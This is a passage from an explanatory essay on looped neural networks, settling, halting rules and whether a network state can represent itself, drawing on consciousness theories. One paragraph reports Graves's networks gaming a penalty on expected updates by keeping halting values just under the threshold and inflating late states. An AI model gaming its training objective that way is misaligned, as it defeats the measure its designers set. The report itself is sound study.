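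The contrast with ordinary language models is smaller than it looks, however, because attention already gives them access to keys and values computed from earlier hidden states, as well as to earlier words. Feeding a state back into the process that produced it also doesn't make the state about itself. When someone adds two long numbers by hand, the 1 they carry comes from the calculation and goes back into it, but it is about the sum. A continuous thought seems similar, because training shaped it only to help with the later steps of the problem.

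Settling weakens the case further. Once the state has settled, the core returns it unchanged, so further loops can't alter the answer. Under the proposal, this is exactly when the state represents itself. In the second model in the table above, with only the last loop's keys and values, accuracy on GSM8K was 47.6% with five loops, 50.1% with 16 and 51.2% with 32, so the loops after the fifth added very little.

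The student's estimate is rough and the teacher still runs one loop afterward, so the student adds less to this argument than it first seems to. Even a perfect student would only show what a root-finder already shows, that a state can be a fixed point without any history of feedback.

A same-order theorist might look instead at attention, which lets a later token's state draw on the states of earlier tokens. One part of the model's overall state then uses other parts, as in the version of the theory that Kriegel came to favor. Once the earlier tokens' states have settled, it no longer matters which loop's keys and values the later token uses. But ordinary transformers use attention in the same way without any loop. The information a later token gets from earlier ones also seems to be about the text, for instance that the omelette has three eggs.

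Keys and values from every loop preserve some information about how the model reached its final state, unlike the settled state of a deep equilibrium model. The model that always ran five loops did much worse when Huang and colleagues replaced this record with keys and values from the last loop alone. It may have done worse just because these were unfamiliar to the earlier loops. In training, each loop had used keys and values from the same loop of earlier tokens, so the first loop had never been trained with those from the last. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model was using information about its own earlier states.

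### What probes find in the states

Researchers can study what information the states carry by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a state as input. Blayney and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answers to multiple-choice science questions. For Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose steeply over about the first ten loops and then leveled off. The early loops therefore make information about the answer easier to extract.

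Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see which word that state would produce. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used this and a similar method to look for intermediate steps while Huginn did arithmetic without writing out its reasoning. It found little evidence of an orderly sequence of steps, though the results don't rule one out. Running more loops also didn't make up for the lack of written steps. Huginn solved between 25% and 38% of GSM8K problems with written steps, depending on how strictly the answers were scored, and did much worse without them.

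Measurements by Huang and colleagues suggest that a settled state also repeats much of the input. In models that use Parcae's form of injection, they compared the part of the state that the loop carries forward with the text that the model injects. At the fixed point, the two pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

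All of this information is about the text or the problem. The closest thing to information about the state itself is whether the answer it leads to will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trains probes to predict this from the states of an Ouro model before the answer appears, without changing the model's weights. It also examines Huginn and an ordinary 40-layer transformer for comparison.

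A probe could succeed at this without finding anything about the state, just by detecting that a problem is hard, since hard problems lead to more wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would help to separate information about the state from problem difficulty. Even then, the probe would be using the information, as the classifier of Hopfield states did, and whether the model itself uses it would remain a separate question.

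*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) addresses this question more directly. Language models' hidden states often contain information about whether an answer is right that the models don't express when asked to check it. If looping gave a model better access to its own states, more loops should narrow the gap between what probes can extract and what the model reports. The paper compares the two across loops, and separately tests whether looping improves a model's awareness of its internal representations. It concludes that the results "challenge our idealized view" of looped models' capacity for introspection.

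The states may also carry information about how long the loop has been running. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model could count its loops using the steady drift of a slider. That would be information about the process rather than the problem, but they don't show that anything in the model uses it, and sliders are very rare. Any state that is still settling carries some information about the loop count, because its distance from the endpoint depends on how many loops have passed, but a settled state carries none, as in the deep equilibrium models. When Geiping and colleagues gave the core the loop number as an extra input, the resulting models didn't work beyond the number of loops they had run in training.

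## Settling time and learned halting as access to a network's own state

A looped model's settled state does not show how many loops have passed, or even that it has settled. For example, the unit z = tanh(0.5z + x), used above to illustrate equilibrium models, settles at 0.462 when its input x is 0.269, but passes through 0.462 on its way to 0.688 when x is 0.5.

To tell these cases apart, a process would have to compare the state with its successor. The residual is the result of that comparison, so a network with access to its own residual would have information about itself that a settled state alone does not provide. This information is also useful to engineers because a program can use it to determine when to stop computing.

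### Estimating the distance left

Here is the unit's path from 0 with the input at 0.5. The ratio is each residual divided by the one before it.

| State | Residual | Ratio | Estimated distance left | True distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | | | 0.688 |
| 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.35 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
| 0.624 | 0.047 | 0.29 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| 0.671 | 0.013 | 0.27 | 0.0174 | 0.0173 |
| 0.683 | 0.003 | 0.27 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |

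If every later residual is a fraction q of the one before, the remaining steps add up to r + qr + q²r + ... = r/(1 − q), where r is the current residual. The fourth column gives this sum as an estimate of the distance left. The first estimate is about 10% too large because the ratio has not yet leveled off, but the last two are almost exact.

The residual alone would not be enough to estimate the distance left, which is about 1.4 times the residual when q is 0.27 but 20 times when q is 0.95. Estimating q takes three successive states, and the unit keeps only one. The table therefore contains information about the unit's state that can be right or wrong, but the unit doesn't calculate or use any of it.

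As a shortcut, a separate unit could in principle learn to estimate from the present state whether more updates are worthwhile, because the state and the input together determine the next state and therefore the residual.

### Halting units

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit of this kind to recurrent networks. After each update, the unit takes a weighted sum of the state's values and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it stops after the third update. Its output is then a weighted average of the three updates' outputs, with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The last weight is 0.6 rather than 0.7 so that the weights add up to 1. Training penalizes both mistakes and computing time, and the engineer chooses how heavily to penalize time.

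In one test, the network had to decide whether a list of up to 64 nonzero entries contained an odd number of 1s. Without a halting unit, it made one pass and got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With a halting unit and a small enough time penalty, the average error was below 5%, and the more successful networks used more updates on longer lists.

The halting unit learns when further computing no longer helps enough to justify the penalty for it, and training doesn't require the state to have settled by then. When Graves trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia's text, the networks made extra updates at spaces, commas and full stops, but not on random ID numbers. The next digit of an ID number is very uncertain, but more computing wouldn't make it easier to predict.

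The halting values can also fail to reflect when the answer is ready. In one variant, Graves penalized networks for the expected number of updates. The networks learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold, keep the following ones at zero, and stop much later. This gave the late states little weight in the average, but the networks made those states so large that they still dominated it.

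In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) treat the halting value as the probability of stopping now if the network has not already stopped. The values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 then give a 10% chance of stopping at the first update, 27% at the second and 44% at the third. They trained the network on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested it on lists with 49 to 96, where it was almost perfect and Graves's method did no better than guessing. It used about five updates, compared with about three on an easier version of the task. But because the program draws the stopping point at random, stopping is only weak evidence that the network's answer was ready.

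### Comparing one loop with the next

Other programs need no halting unit because they measure the change between loops directly. Geiping and colleagues' language model Huginn can stop when its predictions for the next token stop changing. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities from two successive loops, and the model stops when this falls below 0.0005. If there were only two possible words, the model would stop after a change from 70% and 30% to 71% and 29%, which gives a divergence of about 0.0002, but continue after a change to 72% and 28%, which gives about 0.001.

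Huginn needed no special training to stop early. It ran 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. Stopping early barely lowered its score on a test of conversation, from 5.63 to 5.56.

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rule for a network that chooses actions. One of its tasks was Boxoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and can't pull them back. More than 95% of runs stopped before the limit of 16 loops, and the network was as successful as one that always used all 16. As it looped, its states carried more information about the game. Probes identified the best next push 50% of the time after one loop and 75% after 16.

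In games the network solved, the average number of loops rose from about six when one push remained to more than ten when 19 remained. In games it failed to solve, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to difficulty. A long settling time therefore indicated a hard position only in games the network could solve, which limits its use as a measure of confidence.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, measure the change in the latent state instead of the output. At each loop, their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model computes

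r = max|z − f(z, x)| / max|f(z, x)|

where each maximum is over all the units (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The program stops when r falls below 0.1. In the one-unit example, it would stop at 0.671, because the change from 0.624 is only 7% of the new value. The state would still be about 2.5% short of the fixed point.

The model has 7 million parameters and solved 94.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Movahedi and colleagues also compared their rule with a learned halting unit on a task that requires tracking five objects through a series of shuffles. They trained the networks on series of 32 shuffles and tested them on series of 128. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model got 98.1% right. A Tiny Recursive Model adapted to the task got 91.4% with a fixed number of loops, but only 65.3% with the learned halting unit.

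The original Tiny Recursive Model also has a halting unit, but nothing uses the unit's value when the model solves new puzzles. The value may still carry information about the model's state.

Some states circle a fixed point without reaching it. Movahedi and colleagues' program can move such a state part of the way toward f(z, x) instead of all the way, and it takes smaller steps when the residual stops improving. The sign-reversed unit from earlier alternates between 0.9575 and −0.9575. If a program moves it only halfway toward its next value at each update, it goes from 0.9575 to 0 and stays there. The state 0 is an unstable fixed point of the unit's own map, so the unit would not have settled there without the program.

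### Stopping too early and too late

A program that stops a network when its updates become small can stop it during a slow drift, before it has settled. The unit with the map tanh(2x − 0.54), described earlier, stays positive for a while before it ends up near −0.99. If it starts at 0.9575, a rule with a 10% tolerance would stop it at the first update, which changes its value by only 9%. A 1% tolerance would stop it a little later, during the slowest part of its drift.

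A state that keeps changing direction can also cause problems for a halting rule. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, found that the steps in a small looped language model shrank quickly while their direction kept changing. They propose stopping when the difference between one step and the next, which they call acceleration, is small twice in a row. Raising the threshold for this difference from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality. With a rule based on step size alone, predictions got worse once the threshold passed 0.001.

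Requiring two small values in a row may explain some of this advantage. Late in training, successive steps pointed roughly 50 to 60 degrees apart, and for two equal steps at those angles the acceleration is 84% to 100% of the step size. Acceleration also has the weakness that it is zero for a state that moves by the same amount in the same direction on every loop, however far the state eventually goes.

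Even a state that really has settled can give a wrong answer. Park and Rusch let the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model run for up to 35,000 loops on each Sudoku. It always stopped, after a median of 122 loops, but on 8.9% of the puzzles it stopped with a wrong grid. In these cases, as with the false attractors of equilibrium models, a low residual could accurately measure how little the state was changing and still be a misleading sign that the answer was right.

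How reliably a low residual indicates a correct answer depends on which attractors the network has. Huang and colleagues ran 256 Sudokus from 512 random starting states and describe four cases. A network may have no correct attractor for a puzzle, both correct and incorrect ones, a correct one with a small basin, or a correct one with a large basin. A falling residual reliably accompanies a falling error only in the last case. In the first case, neither more loops nor more starting states help.

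The opposite mistake is to continue after the answer is ready. Park and Rusch found that part of the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model's state flips back and forth near a solution and fades slowly, which slows the settling of the rest of the state. Removing that part's effect reduced the median settling time from 218 passes through a layer to 162.

Suppressing this motion too soon can make the model less accurate. When Park and Rusch halved it before the answer had stabilized, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, although the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 13.1. Halving it afterward made no difference. The residual can't be used to tell whether the motion is helping accuracy.

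Their own network, whose stopping rule ignores certain rotations of the state, stopped after a median of 27 loops and was wrong only 0.1% of the times it stopped. It failed to stop within the limit on 2% of the Sudokus. On mazes with a single solution, its advantage over the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model was much smaller (1.5% wrong stops compared with 1.8%), and it took slightly longer.

### Decision time and confidence

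People also seem to use the time a decision takes as evidence about whether it is right. In 2014 Roozbeh Kiani, Leah Corthell and Michael Shadlen asked people to judge which way a noisy field of dots was moving and to report their certainty in the same response. People were more certain when the motion was stronger and less certain when they took longer, even when they chose the wrong direction. A change to the display that lengthened decisions without making them less accurate also lowered certainty.

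A settling network can show why time would be informative. Let a unit start at 0 and follow the map tanh(2x + e), where e is the evidence for a positive answer. Suppose the unit has decided once it passes 0.9:

| Evidence e | Updates needed to pass 0.9 | Settled state while the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.973 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.959 |
| 0.002 | 11 | 0.958 |

Weak evidence makes the decision slower, but the settled states are close together. If the evidence then disappears, all three units settle at 0.9575 and carry no information about how strong the evidence was. To use decision time as a guide to confidence, the system must record that time outside the settled state.

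A person's record of how long they took to answer need not involve special access to their own mind. A friend with a stopwatch could also time the answer and become less confident in it because it was slow. Unlike the friend, the person has access to the evidence as it builds up, and Kiani and colleagues' results suggest that certainty depends on this evidence as well as on time.

In 2010, Andrea Insabato and colleagues proposed a mechanism using a model with spiking neurons. In its first network, two groups of neurons compete until one wins, and the random timing of spikes makes the outcome vary. A second attractor network receives the first one's activity and decides whether to keep the first choice or abandon it and start again. It can do this without a clock because the strength of the evidence also affects how the first network's neurons fire. In the one-unit example, the settled values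 likewise differ slightly while the evidence lasts.

The second network has a better claim to represent the first network's state than the first network does, because it takes in information about that state, uses the information to control what happens next, and can be wrong. For example, random spikes might lead it to settle on keeping a choice supported by little evidence.

### Where the information is

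These systems differ in what the signal depends on and which part of the system has it:

| System | What the signal depends on | What has the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Graves's networks and PonderNet | The current state | A halting unit |
| Huginn and Looped Actor | Two successive outputs | The program |
| Fixed-Point Reasoning Model | The state and its successor | The program |
| Insabato's model | The first network's activity | A second network |

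Settling alone does not give the settling state the signal in any of these cases. The program's measurement is like an engineer's reading of a gauge. It affects when the network stops, but the network can settle in exactly the same way without it. The halting unit and the second network are closer to what higher-order theorists describe, a separate state M\* that monitors a state M. They also share the higher-order theory's problem of a missing target, since an engineer could hold a halting unit at 1 when no answer was ready.

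Settling times and halting values are still far from what higher-order theorists have in mind, which is a thought about a particular experience, such as the thought that one is seeing a tomato. A network could produce the same halting value, say 0.7, for two entirely different puzzles. The orienting signal in adaptive resonance theory is similar, since it registers how good a match is but not what matched.

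A same-order theorist could count the halting unit as part of the state it monitors. On Kriegel's view, some real process would then have to integrate the two. Graves's method offers a candidate, because it uses the halting values to average the successive states and carries this average forward to the next input. The halting values therefore help determine the later state, but they generally can't be recovered from the average. An average of 0.5 could come from giving equal weight to states of 0.2 and 0.8, or from a single state of 0.5.

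### A state that includes its own change

A more direct design would store the latest change as part of the state. In the one-unit example, the state would be a pair (z, d), where z follows the usual map and d is the change in z at the last update. Starting from (0, 0), the pair becomes (0.462, 0.462), then (0.624, 0.162), then (0.671, 0.047), and settles at (0.688, 0). One part of the state, d, now carries information about whether another part, z, is changing.

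This information can also be wrong. Suppose a disturbance pushes z from 0.688 down to 0.5 but leaves d at 0. The pair (0.5, 0) then indicates that z is steady, although the next update will raise it by 0.135. After that update, d is 0.135, which correctly records the change. If the state 0.688 represented itself simply by being 0.688, this kind of error would be impossible.

Park and Rusch's network similarly carries momentum, a running average of the changes its layers propose, alongside its main state and feeds it back into those layers. Removing the momentum lowered accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 97.9% to 87.8%, so the network evidently uses it, but the share of wrong stops stayed at 0.1%. When Park and Rusch added momentum to a network built like the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, accuracy was 77.0% and 23.0% of its stops were wrong. Momentum therefore does not by itself give a network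 reliable information about whether its answer is ready.

Including a rate of change in the state doesn't always make that rate a representation either. A swinging pendulum's state includes both its speed and its angle, but we need not suppose that the speed is about the angle, since it is just part of how the pendulum moves. Momentum in Park and Rusch's network is partly like this, because it helps determine the next step. In the one-unit design, by contrast, d has no effect on z, so it is purely a record, and it does nothing until something uses it.

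Suppose that the network answers only when d is below 0.01, and that training shaped it to do so because early answers were often wrong. The halting rule is now a consumer of d. If a disturbance leaves the pair at (0.5, 0), the network answers too soon, and the mistake is due to d. On accounts that explain content by use, this is a reasonable case of one part of a state representing another, as in Kriegel's later version of same-order theory. It is still far from an experience, and d represents only how much z is changing, not what z is about.

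The value d is about z whether or not the pair is at a fixed point, because of how the network produces and uses d. At (0.624, 0.162), d correctly indicates that z is still changing, and the network waits. Once the pair has settled at (0.688, 0), d correctly indicates that z is steady, and the network answers.
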